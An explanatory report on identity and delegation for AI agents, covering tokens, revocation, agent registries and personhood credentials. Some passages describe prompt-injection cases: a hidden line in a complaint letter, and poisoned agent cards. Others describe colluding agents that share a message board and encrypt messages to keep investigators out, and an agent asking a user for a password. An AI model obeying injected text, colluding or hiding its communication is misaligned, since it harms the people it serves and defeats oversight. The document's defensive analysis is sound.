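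The planner can add restrictions to a macaroon without contacting a server, which helps when it starts hundreds of sub-agents. But only a party that knows the secret key k can verify the restricted macaroon. A later design called Biscuit uses public-key signatures, so any service with the public key can verify a token. A plain macaroon is also a bearer token, meaning anyone who holds it can use it, and it doesn't show who added each restriction.

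Even a perfect guarantee covers only one chain. Suppose an agent works for two employees, one allowed to read names and the other diagnoses. Each gives it a properly narrowed token, but together the tokens let the agent read more than either employee could. The insurer's shared folder had the same problem. South reports that no popular protocol supports agents that serve teams whose members have different permissions.

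### Stolen and canceled tokens

A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen token, and tying the token to a key makes it harder to use at all. An OAuth extension called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) puts a fingerprint of the agent's public key in the token. With each request, the agent signs a new statement that includes the request's address and the time. A thief who has copied only the token can't produce that signature.

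Drift's customers needed this kind of protection. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that on September 14 the IETF's OAuth group discussed an alternative to DPoP based on a general standard for signing web requests. The next day, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on keeping tokens away from attackers. None of these measures helps when an attacker misleads the agent, because the agent itself signs the request.

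Canceling a task may not end every agent's access right away. If the employee cancels at 10:03, the authorization server can immediately refuse new exchanges, so the mailer never gets a token. But the researcher already has one. RFC 8693 doesn't require a link between a new token and the one it came from, so canceling the planner's token may not cancel the researcher's. If the database checks signatures itself, without contacting the authorization server, it will accept the researcher's token until it expires at 10:07. The researcher can read only one claim, but an agent with wider rights that read ten files a second could read 2,400 in those four minutes.

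The database could instead check every request with the authorization server, which would make cancellation almost immediate. An agent making ten requests a second would require 3,000 checks during the life of one five-minute token. For 1,000 such agents, the server would handle 10,000 checks a second, compared with about three token exchanges a second if the database relied on the tokens alone. A sensible compromise is to check with the server only before actions that are hard to undo, such as payments. Even immediate cancellation cannot recall a sent email or make an agent's operator forget a file it has read.

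Tasks that last for hours need a way to renew their tokens, and each renewal is a chance to check whether the task should continue. Nobody made that check for the Drift tokens. If the server renews tokens automatically, a five-minute token gives little more protection than a permanent one against an intruder who controls the agent.

### What did the user actually approve?

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, a January 2025 paper by South, Marro and colleagues, proposes a more explicit record of the authority a user grants an agent, using three tokens. One identifies the user, another describes the agent, and a delegation token links the two and lists the agent's permissions and limits. A service can then check both who delegated the authority and which agent is using it.

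South, Marro and colleagues also propose translating a user's plain-language instructions into structured access rules that people can inspect. This is useful because few people will write access rules by hand, but the translation can be wrong. "Don't spend much" might become a limit of $100 or $1,000. Every later signature would protect that figure from tampering, even if it wasn't what the user meant.

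Payments need especially good evidence, since a customer may later deny agreeing to a purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed statements called mandates. A customer who is present signs a mandate for the exact items and price, while one who won't be present signs a mandate in advance with conditions, such as a direct flight to Lisbon on May 3 for under $400. The merchant or payment company can check the purchase against those conditions.

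A mandate helps settle who should pay when an agent exceeds its budget, a question raised in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026). If the customer signed a $400 limit and the agent spent $600, the dispute is fairly easy to settle. If the agent bought a $390 flight that leaves at 4 a.m., it obeyed the mandate, even if the customer would not have chosen that flight.

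If the agent gives copies of the mandate to five sub-agents, they could spend almost $2,000 without any purchase exceeding the limit. Checking the signature on each copy wouldn't prevent this, so someone also has to count all purchases against the same mandate.

The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is looking at ways to give agents authenticators tied to their users' identities. NIST says this work is in its early phases. In *Agents are going rogue, and it’s up to the identity sector*, McConvey (2026) lists FIDO among several organizations building ways for people to approve what agents do.

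Consumers are a harder case than employees. The insurer can require its own AI agents to use separate identities, but it has little control over a customer's agent. It may not notice the agent if the customer has shared a password with it. NIST argues that the secure method will also have to be the easy one, or people will keep sharing passwords. That seems right, given how few people turned on two-factor authentication when it was optional.

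### Standards and products at the end of 2026

So far, the IETF has mostly tried to combine existing standards. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is a draft framework based on WIMSE and OAuth. The July text (IETF, 2026) defines no new protocols and is meant to identify gaps in existing ones. The WIMSE group has since agreed to work on the draft, and a working group version replaced it by September 9, but it isn't yet a finished standard. In April, Otsuka and colleagues noted that the security sections of an IETF draft with the same approach were marked as still to be done.

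Some basic questions remain open. At the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, the OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed in a joint session whether an OAuth client identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. Flanagan gives the example of an agent that creates a sub-agent, and asks what the service dealing with the sub-agent needs to know. The distinction matters for the insurer because if all hundred copies of the researcher have one name, they are sharing an identity again.

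Another session, on Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT), was a preliminary meeting of the kind the IETF uses to explore whether a topic needs a working group. The agenda covered the difference between logging and auditing, three use cases and a possible charter, and barred presentations of draft solutions. A common standard for tracing what agents did is therefore at an earlier stage than standards for naming them.

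NIST is also still working out its guidance. Its August post recommends OAuth and SPIFFE as a starting point and mentions transaction tokens, an emerging specification for carrying details of the original authorization through a series of calls. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) added design principles. Both posts are non-binding.

Companies are already selling parts of the design. HashiCorp's Vault 1.21, which manages passwords and keys, accepts SPIFFE identities. In November, FusionAuth added RFC 8693 token exchange to its login software for agents that act for users. *FusionAuth Adds OAuth Controls for Customer AI Agents* (Cyber Jack, 2026) reports that the release is meant to limit agents' permissions and preserve audit records. In September, *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) described Nvidia's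 Open Agent Safety Platform, which combines software controls on running agents with optional hardware monitoring.

Product announcements are weak evidence of how widely companies use these features. In a March reply to NIST, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) said that agent systems expect fine-grained results while identity infrastructure is still maturing. The adoption figures in Otsuka and colleagues' April report are consistent with this.

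### What a correct chain can miss

With the new tokens, the insurer's log would show that the researcher opened claim 30466 at the planner's request, under employee 118's authority. Investigators would no longer start by assuming that the employee had opened it, and administrators could stop only the researcher.

A delegation chain records who granted authority, so it can miss the source of a prompt injection. Suppose the planner is allowed to read 200 claims, and an injection in the letter causes the reader to lead the planner to fetch the wrong one. The chain for that request contains the employee, the planner and the researcher, but not the reader or the letter, because neither granted any authority. The investigator would need a separate record of what the planner had read before it made the request. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, NIST's project includes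 tracking the source of prompts and data, which could fill this gap.

A chain also doesn't show whether the agent is following its principal's intent. South points out that a person using ordinary software expresses intent through clear actions, such as pressing a button. An agent may have to infer it from a long email thread or a scanned invoice. Suppose the complaint letter contains a hidden line telling the mailer to promise a full refund. The mailer sends one reply to the address on file, as its token allows, and the insurer has made a promise that nobody there intended. Narrower rights would not help unless the mail service also checked the reply's content.

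Two agents can also collude under valid chains. If the billing agent works for one employee and the statistics agent for another, their tokens lead back to different people, and nothing in either token shows that the agents are matching names to diagnoses. The "sub" field helps when the agents work for the same person, because a service can add up the requests made under employee 118's authority and apply one limit to the total, or keep the single history that Brewer and Nash's rule requires. But an attacker who controls a thousand user accounts would still appear as a thousand different subjects.

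Some agents don't use these tokens. South notes that an agent controlling a web browser can bypass the authorization built into APIs. If it clicks through the insurer's website in the employee's open session, the site receives the employee's cookie but no delegation chain. An organization can block this on its own systems, but many consumer websites offer no suitable API, so the agent may need the browser to do its job.

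More detailed chains also reveal more about people. Flanagan describes a user who wants a flight that suits a medical condition, fits a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline, the payment company and the hotel each need only part of that information. If every token carries the same user identifier, the companies could combine what they know. An authorization server can reduce this risk by giving each service a different identifier for the same user, but this makes misuse across services harder to trace.

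### Approval fatigue

Asking the user before each important step is one way to check intent, but South expects users to face thousands of authorization requests as agents multiply, and warns that they will start approving them by reflex. If an employee supervises ten agents and each asks for approval six times an hour, the employee receives 480 requests in an eight-hour day. Reading each one for 20 seconds would take 160 minutes, so the employee would probably stop reading them.

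NIST compares this to an attack on two-factor authentication in which an intruder who has the victim's password sends login prompts to the victim's phone until the victim approves one. With agents, ordinary work can already produce a flood of prompts, so an attacker only needs to add one more. The approval also makes the log misleading, because it records that the employee authorized the action. Investigators could then blame someone who had merely clicked "allow" after approving hundreds of other prompts that day.

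Better technology for delivering the prompts won't solve this. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, a standard that can ask a person for approval on a separate device, cannot keep up with autonomous agents. A signature from a security key would be stronger proof that the employee approved a request, but it would not show that the employee had read it.

Requests for input can also be risky. MCP lets an agent ask the user for more information during a task, and NIST warns that an agent could use this feature to request a password. The agent could then impersonate the user, which would defeat the purpose of giving it a separate identity. MCP's documentation warns against using the feature for sensitive information.

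NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one way to reduce the number of prompts. The user approves a plan at the start and is prompted again only if the agent needs to depart from it. In the insurer's example, the employee could approve the planner's three rights together instead of approving each sub-agent's token. But South points out that authorizing a flexible agent in advance conflicts with least privilege, because nobody knows exactly what it will need.

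For 200 letters, the insurer could ask for 200 separate approvals, each giving access to one claim, or a single approval covering all 200. With a single approval, one malicious letter could expose any of the 200 claims. Ten approvals of 20 letters each would limit that exposure to 20 claims, and an employee might actually read ten requests.

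## How can agents of different owners recognize each other, and who would run the system?

The insurer could narrow and cancel its own agents' tokens because it ran the authorization server that issued them, but it has no such control over other owners' agents. Suppose a garage's agent asks the insurer's payment agent for $6,000 for a repair. The garage has no login at the insurer, and the two businesses share no administrator. The payment agent has to work out whether the other agent belongs to the garage and whether the insurer should pay that garage.

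### Agent cards and look-alike names

Under Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced for communication between agents, an operator publishes an agent card, a file at a standard web address that lists the agent's name, skills and connection details. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) compares the agent card to a business card, since anyone can print a business card claiming to be a doctor.

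An operator can sign the card, but A2A doesn't require it. According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a signature helps a client confirm that nobody has altered the card. The client still has to decide whether to trust the signer, because a fraudster can sign a false card with a valid key.

Attackers can also choose names that resemble real ones. *Deep Dive MCP and A2A Attack Vectors for AI Agents* gives the example of finance-rep0rting-agent.com, with a zero in place of the letter "o". *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment agent told to wire $50,000 to a supplier. An attacker with a look-alike domain can present a valid web certificate for it, because the most common kind of certificate proves only that somebody controls the domain. If the insurer saved the garage's exact domain when it approved the garage, its agent can easily reject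 a look-alike. The danger is greatest at first contact, when an agent has no saved name to compare with.

Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) shows how a malicious operator can attack other agents by putting instructions in an agent card. An agent that reads the card to choose a helper may obey them. This is prompt injection, and signing the card wouldn't prevent it.

### One credential, from issue to revocation

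The garage needs someone the insurer trusts to vouch for it. Many proposals handle this with two standards from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). A decentralized identifier (DID) is an identifier that its owner creates, often from a public key, instead of receiving it from a company. Looking it up returns a document with the owner's current public keys. A verifiable credential is a signed statement about a party, which others can check without contacting the issuer.

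Suppose the garage creates a DID for its agent and asks a national repairers' association to vouch for it:

1. The association inspects the garage. It then issues a signed credential confirming that this DID sends invoices for an approved repairer, valid until June 30, 2027.
2. The insurer's agent sends the garage's agent a fresh random number. The garage's agent presents the credential together with that number and signs both with its private key.
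3. The insurer's agent looks up the DID and checks the signature and the number. It also checks that the association signed the credential, that the credential concerns this DID and has not expired, and that the association is on the insurer's list of trusted issuers.
4. If the garage later loses its approval, the association revokes the credential by changing its entry on a public status list. The insurer's agent consults that list before it pays.

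A thief who copied the credential would fail at step 3 without the garage's private key. The garage can also use the same credential with a second insurer, so neither insurer has to inspect the garage, but both still have to trust the association.

Revocation takes effect only when the insurer's agent downloads the new list. If it does this once a day, a revoked credential can keep working for almost 24 hours. Checking each credential with the association would catch revocations sooner, but it would reveal to the association which garages the insurer was dealing with and when.

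### AgentDID

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built and tested a system of this kind in *AgentDID*. It stores DID records on a blockchain, so no single company runs the directory. Each agent's owner creates an administrative key pair to control changes to the record and an operational key pair to sign everyday messages. If an intruder copies the operational key, the owner can use the administrative key to replace it.

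Before signing a credential, an issuer confirms who owns the agent, tests its tools and runs benchmark tasks. To check which model the agent uses, the issuer sends a new prompt and looks in the answer for a watermark, a hidden pattern that a model can embed in its text and that anyone can detect with public information.

When two agents meet, the verifier first checks the other agent's credentials, much as in the garage example. It then runs two further tests:

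- A readiness probe gives the agent a small task with a deadline. In one example, the agent must summarize a text, look up the date and compute the text's hash using specified tools. The verifier checks the hash exactly and uses a language model to judge the rest.
- A context check compares hashes of the conversation that the two agents have had so far. Different hashes mean that one agent has lost or changed part of it.

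Xu and colleagues registered 100 agents on an Ethereum test network. Each registration took an average of 15.4 seconds and would have cost about $0.88 on the main network. They then ran the full check on 1 to 50 pairs of agents at once, and it took about 13.5 seconds regardless of the number of pairs. Authentication took about 6.5 seconds, most of it spent waiting for the blockchain. The readiness probe took about as long, mainly because of the language model, and the context check took less than a second. With 50 pairs, the system completed 3.25 checks a second.

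The steady timing is encouraging, but 50 pairs is only 100 agents, and Xu and colleagues set out to handle millions. A 13-second delay hardly matters before a $6,000 payment, but it matters more for assistants that run for only a few minutes each, like the thousands used by the online shop imagined in *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* by Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025). Registering 10,000 of these assistants a day would cost the shop about $8,800 daily. It could save that money by giving them all one identity, but then it couldn't tell them apart.

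The experiments measured cost and speed, not resistance to attack. Xu and colleagues offer a security proof, but it assumes, among other things, that nobody can forge signatures or defeat the watermark. Even if those assumptions hold, an agent could pass the watermark test by forwarding the prompt to the model it claims to use, then use a different model for its real work. Matching hashes show that both agents can reproduce the same conversation, but one of them may also be following instructions from elsewhere. The check detects expired credentials but not revoked ones. If the association withdrew the garage's approval in January, the credential would still pass until June 30.

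### Other ways to identify an agent

Websites have a simpler way to recognize visiting bots. In Web Bot Auth, an IETF effort, an operator publishes its public keys on its own domain and its bot signs part of each web request. The site fetches the key and checks the signature, without a blockchain or an outside issuer. However, the signature identifies only the operator, so the site can't use it to tell an account's owner from a thief who uses the same company's agent.

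*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session. The ID could link to past incidents and to the agent that started the instance. If an agent malfunctioned and spammed several forums, each forum could report the same ID to the company running the agent, which could then shut it down. API keys wouldn't allow this, because each forum issues its own.

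The links between IDs are especially useful for groups. In another of Chan and colleagues' examples, a scammer's agent starts sub-agents at several AI companies and has them make phone calls. Investigators could follow the links from any sub-agent back to the original agent. But a user can break a link by copying text into a new session by hand, and people who run their own agents may have no company to issue IDs.

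Huang and colleagues propose a much fuller identity, built on DIDs and credentials. It includes the agent's owner, tools and intended tasks, as well as a hash of its model. A naming service helps agents find one another by skill, and a session authority can end a compromised agent's sessions across different protocols.

The Know Your Agent Operating System (KYA-OS) also uses DIDs and credentials. The identity company Vouched donated it to a standards group in March 2026. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) describes three levels of adoption. The first works with existing login standards, and the second adds full DID checks, revocation and delegation by credential. In early demonstrations, a merchant could verify the agent, the human buyer and the buyer's permission. These levels should make KYA-OS easier to adopt gradually,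 but a merchant will need to know which level an agent has reached.

### What should an agent's identity refer to?

These designs identify different things. A signed web request identifies an operator, while Chan and colleagues' ID identifies a session. The table lists five possible meanings of an agent's identity and the evidence, or attestation, available for each.

| What the identity refers to | Available evidence | What remains unknown |
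|---|---|---|
| Model | A hash of its weights, or a watermark in its text | Which of the many agents using that model this is |
| Running copy | A workload certificate, or a hardware report of the loaded code | How text that the copy reads later will affect it |
| Memory | A hash of the stored conversation | Whether the contents are true or include hostile instructions |
| Configuration | A hash of the agent's instructions and tool settings | Whether the agent will follow those instructions |
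| Owner | A credential from a trusted body, or proof of control over a domain | Whether the owner wanted a particular action |

The hardware report comes from a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that isolates a program even from the machine's owner. The environment can sign a statement of exactly which code it loaded. This is strong evidence about the code, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that the hardware will still run an agent whose reasoning an attacker has hijacked. The report also doesn't guarantee that only one copy of the agent exists, because an operator can run the same code in protected hardware on many machines.

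*Binding Agent ID* (2025) uses a cryptographic proof that a particular program ran, and links the program to its operator through a biometric check. If the program queries a model on another company's servers, the proof doesn't by itself establish which model answered.

The owner matters most for the garage's invoice, because the insurer needs someone to recover the money from if the invoice is false. An investigator trying to find out which of a hundred agents sent it cares more about the running copy, and anyone relying on an earlier audit cares about the model. One identifier can't serve all these purposes well. Nobody could build up a record of the garage's honesty if the identifier changed with every conversation, but if it never changed, an audit could stay attached to it after the audited software was gone.

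### A model replaced overnight

Suppose an auditor tests the garage's agent on Monday and signs a credential confirming that it handles invoices accurately. On Tuesday, the garage's software supplier replaces the agent's model. The agent then sends the insurer an invoice, using the same name, key and instructions as before.

The signed agent card and the audit credential would both still be valid. AgentDID probably wouldn't detect the change either, because it tests for the watermark only when issuing a credential, and the new model could pass the readiness probe.

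Some designs rely on the operator to report the change. In Chan and colleagues' design, the operator would change the part of the ID that identifies the system. Under Courtney and colleagues' Agent Name Service (ANS), the agent would need a new version number and certificate, and a permanent log would record both. The log would show which version the garage had declared at 9 a.m., which would help the insurer in a later dispute, but it wouldn't show which model was running. The garage might not know either, if it rents the model from another company. Such records also go out of date without any dishonesty. Chan and colleagues note that by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its published system card.

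Huang and colleagues' model hash has a similar weakness. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) object in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that the hash is just a recorded claim that depends on an issuer, and that nobody compares it with the running model. They would also monitor the agent's behavior, such as how quickly it responds and how often it refuses requests, and flag any mismatch with its description.

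This could catch an unreported change, though perhaps not by 9 a.m. Suppose the old model refused 3% of requests, the new one refuses none, and the insurer uses a 30-day average. After a full day with the new model, the average would have fallen only to 2.9%. A shorter period would reveal the change sooner but cause more false alarms. In one of Ramil and colleagues' examples, an agent responds in 220 milliseconds when its description specifies under 200. They accept that its server could just be busy.

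Protected hardware could do better if its report covered the model's weights and the insurer asked for a new report before each payment. The garage would then have to run its model on such hardware or find a supplier that did.

The insurer should probably keep recognizing the garage but stop relying on the audit until somebody tests the new model. An employee could approve the $6,000 payment in the meantime. Treating the agent as a stranger would erase any complaints against it, and dishonest sellers in Karten and colleagues' simulated market gained from that kind of fresh start. It would also penalize garages for installing security fixes and so encourage them to hide updates.

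### Who would control the registry?

In June 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced plans to launch ANS as an open standard. ANS builds on the Domain Name System, which directs people to websites. A registration authority confirms that an applicant controls a domain, then issues a certificate for a name that combines the domain with a version number. According to It's FOSS, GoDaddy, which sells domain names, had been running ANS for months before the foundation got involved.

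Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that ANS's registration authority and log are "chokepoints". The authority can revoke a registration, and anyone who stole the log's signing key could make every record in it untrustworthy. An executive at Infoblox, one of the project's backers, therefore overstated the case by promising that ANS would have "no gatekeeper".

ANS lets any organization run a registration authority, so a garage that one authority turned away could apply to another, but this helps only if the insurer accepts the second authority. Similarly, the garage can create a DID without anybody's permission, but it can't make the insurer trust it. Huang and colleagues expect credential issuers to be mostly government agencies and large technology companies. Otsuka and colleagues add that DID systems still need central bodies to coordinate their rules and revocation lists.

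A reasonable safeguard would be to have separate organizations register names, issue credentials and keep the revocation list. If one organization did all three, a dispute with it could shut an agent out everywhere. With separate organizations, the garage could lose its approved-repairer status and still prove its name to customers who don't require that status.

### The people behind the agents

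An ID that many services recognize lets them combine their records about the agent's user, as a shared user identifier in a delegation token does. Chan and colleagues liken this to the cookies that track people across websites, and warn that a government could force an AI company to reveal who is behind an ID. Zero-knowledge proofs offer some protection by letting an agent prove a fact without revealing the underlying data. For example, an agent could prove that its user is over 18 without giving a birth date. But Otsuka and colleagues point out that the timing and pattern of these checks can still reveal a lot.

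Using a different DID with each service would make an agent harder to track, but its good reputation with one service wouldn't carry over to another. The garage can probably accept being tracked, since it wants insurers to know its record. A patient whose agent contacts several clinics has much more to lose from tracking. Flanagan notes that a service can often confirm that an agent has authority without learning who granted it.

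### Weak reasons to join and careless issuers

An ID is of little use to the garage if no insurer checks it, and insurers have little reason to build a way to check IDs while few garages have them. Chan and colleagues suggest that services could limit how many requests an agent makes without an ID, and that governments could require IDs for large financial transactions. They cite encrypted websites as a precedent. Browsers began warning people about unencrypted sites, and a free service called Let's Encrypt made the necessary certificates easy to get.

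But strict requirements can backfire. Otsuka and colleagues warn that employees may move agents without approved IDs to channels their employer can't monitor. Small operators may also lack the staff to manage credentials, even if their agents are trustworthy. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend limited trials in which agents without IDs can still use services. That seems right for reading public pages, but the insurer has good reason to be stricter before it sends $6,000.

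More issuers would make joining easier, but an attacker needs only one careless issuer. Suppose the insurer trusts 50 associations, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of approving a fake garage. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Websites have had this problem for years. In 2011, intruders at the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar issued a false certificate for Google, although Google had never been DigiNotar's customer. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) asks how agent IDs could avoid the known problems of certificate authorities.

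Limiting what each issuer can vouch for would solve part of the problem. For example, the insurer could trust the repairers' association to approve garages but not hospitals. A public log of every credential would also help real garages spot impostors, though perhaps only after the insurer had paid one. The log would also expose information about the businesses listed.

### When the colluding agents have IDs too

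Public keys also help agents working together against a service. The agents that used OpenAI's package store as a message board shared one credential, so a defender with access to the store could have posted misleading notes. If each agent had its own DID, the group could accept only notes signed by known members. The agents could also use one another's public keys to encrypt messages, which would keep investigators from reading them.

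Colluding agents can generate key pairs without any official system, so the risk of collusion doesn't make IDs a bad idea. An official system would add to that risk mainly through a trusted directory, which would make it easier for the agents to find and recognize one another. The directory would also help investigators if the agents signed messages with their registered keys, since the signatures would link each message to an owner. Agents trying to avoid detection would probably use new, unregistered keys instead.

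### What if somebody can forge a signature?

All the cryptographic IDs described here depend on signatures. If an attacker could forge the signature of the repairers' association, they could create any number of fake garages that appear approved. In AgentDID, an attacker who could forge signatures from an agent's administrative key could take over the agent's record and replace its other keys.

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5 therefore matter here. The companies said the public faced no immediate threat, and they did not say that anyone could forge the signatures on DIDs, credentials or agent cards. AgentDID's prototype uses a common type of signature called ECDSA, but the companies named no algorithms, so it is unclear whether ECDSA is affected.

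Agent identity systems could switch to the post-quantum standards, which do not have these weaknesses. The main signature standard among them, ML-DSA, produces signatures of at least 2,420 bytes, compared with about 65 for AgentDID's. That would roughly triple the size of an average AgentDID credential, which is now 1.23 kilobytes. The larger size is manageable, but owners, issuers and verifiers would have to switch together. If ECDSA turned out to be weak, an insurer that kept accepting it because some garages hadn't switched would also be accepting forgeries.

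## Can the number of identities per person be limited?

A registry can show the insurer which garage sent an invoice, but it doesn't stop one dishonest owner from registering a thousand agents under different names. Preventing that requires making identities scarce, or at least expensive. Some proposals tie identities to people, who are hard to copy. Others limit what each identity can do or require its owner to put up money.

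### Personhood credentials

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets two requirements for a credential that shows only that its holder is a distinct human being. Each issuer gives a person at most one credential, and nobody can trace or link its uses, even if issuers and services pool their records.

Suppose the shop that gives each new customer a $20 credit starts to require such a credential. In one design that Adler and colleagues sketch, it would work like this:

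1. The issuer checks that the applicant is a real person whom it hasn't enrolled before. It can inspect a passport, scan an iris or fingerprint, or rely on people it has already enrolled to vouch for the applicant.
2. The applicant's phone generates a key pair and keeps the private key. The issuer adds the public key to a list of valid keys. It can note that somebody has used this passport without noting which key went with it.
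3. When the applicant signs up at the shop, the phone gives a zero-knowledge proof that it holds the private key for some public key on the list. The shop doesn't learn which one.
4. The phone also computes a code from the credential and the shop's name, and the shop stores it. If the same person tries to open a second account, the phone produces the same code and the shop refuses.

Cryptographers call this code a nullifier. Digital cash systems use a similar number to stop people from spending a coin twice. Each shop receives a different code for the same person, so shops can't compare codes to find out that they share a customer.

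Adler and colleagues recommend that credentials expire or that issuers regularly recheck holders, to limit theft and resale. But a renewed credential would have a new key, which would normally produce a new code. If credentials expired every month, one person could collect 12 credits a year, and a banned customer could return to the shop. To prevent this, the issuer would have to carry something over from the old credential, or the shop would have to recheck all its accounts at each renewal.

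The design assumes that AI cannot appear in person or break advanced cryptography. The second assumption is weaker than it was in 2024 because of the flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December.

Adler and colleagues would also accept a looser limit than one credential per person. They want several issuers, so that no single organization can shut someone out or force everyone through the same check. If the shop accepts credentials from three issuers, one person might claim $60 instead of $20, which is still far less than the $200,000 that 10,000 false accounts could cost.

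### Vouching for agents

An agent has no iris to scan, and its operator can copy it almost for free. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) concludes that proof of personhood doesn't transfer to agents, and that they need some other basis for uniqueness, such as collateral. Another approach is to count the people behind the agents.

A service could let each person vouch for up to five agents by offering five numbered slots. The phone would compute each agent's code from the credential, the service's name and a slot number, and prove that the slot number was between one and five. A sixth agent would have to reuse a slot, which would repeat a code. The service could therefore enforce the limit without learning which agents belonged to the same person. Adler and colleagues also describe a version that links a person's agents without naming the person, so that a service could suspend all of them when one causes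 harm.

World, an identity network co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, launched a system of this kind in March 2026. Its AgentKit software lets people who have had their irises scanned delegate their World ID to AI agents. The search service Exa uses AgentKit to ration free searches. According to Exa's *What is AgentKit?*, an agent without an API key first receives a request for payment that includes a challenge. The agent signs the challenge, and Exa looks up the signing key in a shared registry, which returns an anonymous number for the human behind the agent. Each human gets 100 free searches a month across all their agents, after which the agents have to pay.

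Exa doesn't limit how many agents a person can have, but even 1,000 agents would share the same 100 free searches. However, the shared registry may give less privacy than Adler and colleagues want if it returns the same number to every service.

World also tested a purchase limit by offering 500 hats, one per verified human. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans* reports that people claimed all 500 through their agents, and that creating extra agents didn't make anyone eligible for more than one. The limit worked, but a promotional hat gives attackers little reason to buy other people's credentials.

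*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a Chinese scheme that puts more weight on accountability. The police ministry verifies a person's identity, and a second organization links an anonymous identifier for that person to the agent's public key. Neither has all the records linking a person to an agent, but together they could work out who owns it. The owner has to register each new agent deliberately, although sub-agents on the same MCP server can inherit the parent's key pair. A service would then have trouble telling them apart, as it does when agents share a password. Registration is voluntary under current law.

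### How many people have enrolled?

World is a useful test of whether people will accept an iris scan. Privacy Guides' *Sam Altman Wants Your Eyeball* (2025) cites the project's figures of 26 million sign-ups, 12 million of them verified. By April 2026, almost 18 million people had verified at an Orb, World's scanning device, according to InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома* (2026). At the pace between those two counts, World would take about 150 years to reach its target of one billion.

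Growth could speed up if more services required a World ID, but progress in 2026 was mixed. TechSpot's *Sam Altman's other startup is laying off workers* (2026) reports that World's developer cut jobs in June and had struggled to show how the Orb could make money. It also reports new partnerships with Tinder, Zoom and Docusign. In October, World made its identity app available in more than 150 countries, but EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* notes that people must still visit an Orb to prove they are unique humans.

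World also offers easier checks. Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV AI agent management role with selfie biometrics* lists a selfie as the lowest of three levels, below an official ID and the Orb. A service that accepts selfies can reach many more people, but its identities are much less scarce because AI can now produce convincing fake selfies.

### Tokens that limit actions

A service worried about floods of requests may not need to know how many people it is dealing with. It can require an anonymous token for each request and limit how many tokens each client gets. Privacy Pass, which the IETF standardized in 2024, supports this with blind signatures:

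1. The client picks a random number and disguises it by combining it with a second, secret number.
2. The issuer checks that the client is within its allowance and signs the disguised number without seeing the original.
3. The client removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number.
4. The client sends the number and signature to the service, which checks the signature and refuses any number that it has seen before.

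The issuer knows who received tokens but can't recognize a token when somebody uses it, and the service can check that the token is valid without learning who received it. A newer design, Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials, replaces a batch of tokens with one credential that the client can use a fixed number of times at each site. It works much like the agent slots, because a client that exceeds the limit has to repeat a code.

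The tokens only preserve whatever limit the issuer enforces, so someone who registers as 1,000 clients still gets 1,000 allowances. An issuer could give tokens only to people who have a personhood credential, a particular kind of phone, or a paid account.

### Deposits and the price of cheating

A service can discourage false identities without checking who anyone is if cheating costs more than it earns. The condition is:

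n × c > G

Here n is the number of identities the attacker needs, c is the cost of each and G is the total gain. At $0.20 each, 1,000 identities cost $200. If each identity earns a $20 credit at the shop, the total gain is $20,000 and the attacker's profit is $19,800.

Now suppose the shop also takes a $50 deposit from each new customer, refunds it after a month, and keeps it if the account turns out to be false. The attacker has as much as $50,000 at risk. But the expected cost depends on q, the share of false accounts that the shop detects before refunding the deposits:

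expected cost = n × (c + q × deposit)

| False accounts detected in time | Expected loss of deposits | Total expected cost | Expected profit on $20,000 in credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $50,000 | $50,200 | −$30,200 |
| 40% | $20,000 | $20,200 | −$200 |
| 10% | $5,000 | $5,200 | $14,800 |
| 1% | $500 | $700 | $19,300 |

These figures assume that the attacker spends each credit before the shop catches the account. At a detection rate of 1%, the deposit would have to be at least $1,980 to remove the profit, and no honest customer would pay that for a $20 credit.

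But if the shop can link one caught account to the others, the attacker loses nearly all of the $50,000, even at a 1% detection rate. Deposits therefore work best for a service that is already good at linking accounts.

An undetected attacker gets the deposits back and loses only the interest on them. At 5% a year, that is about $208 for $50,000 held for a month. An attacker with only $5,000 could reuse it to open 100 accounts a month and reach 1,000 in ten months.

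Deposits can also hurt honest customers. If the shop wrongly flags 1% of 100,000 customers, 1,000 people lose $50 each. The shop would profit from those mistakes, so an independent party should hold the money and hear appeals.

World's engineers argue that making agents pay can't distribute scarce goods fairly. In DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, one of them gives the example of event tickets, which agents able to pay could easily monopolize. This is a good argument for a limit per person. If a $100 ticket resells for $400, a scalper can afford a deposit on each ticket that is too large for some fans.

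### Computational puzzles

Puzzles require computing time instead of money. They need no issuer or documents, and they can slow a flood of requests. But they are a poor way to limit identities, because the fast server in Douceur's example can solve 1,000 puzzles in the time an old phone takes to solve one.

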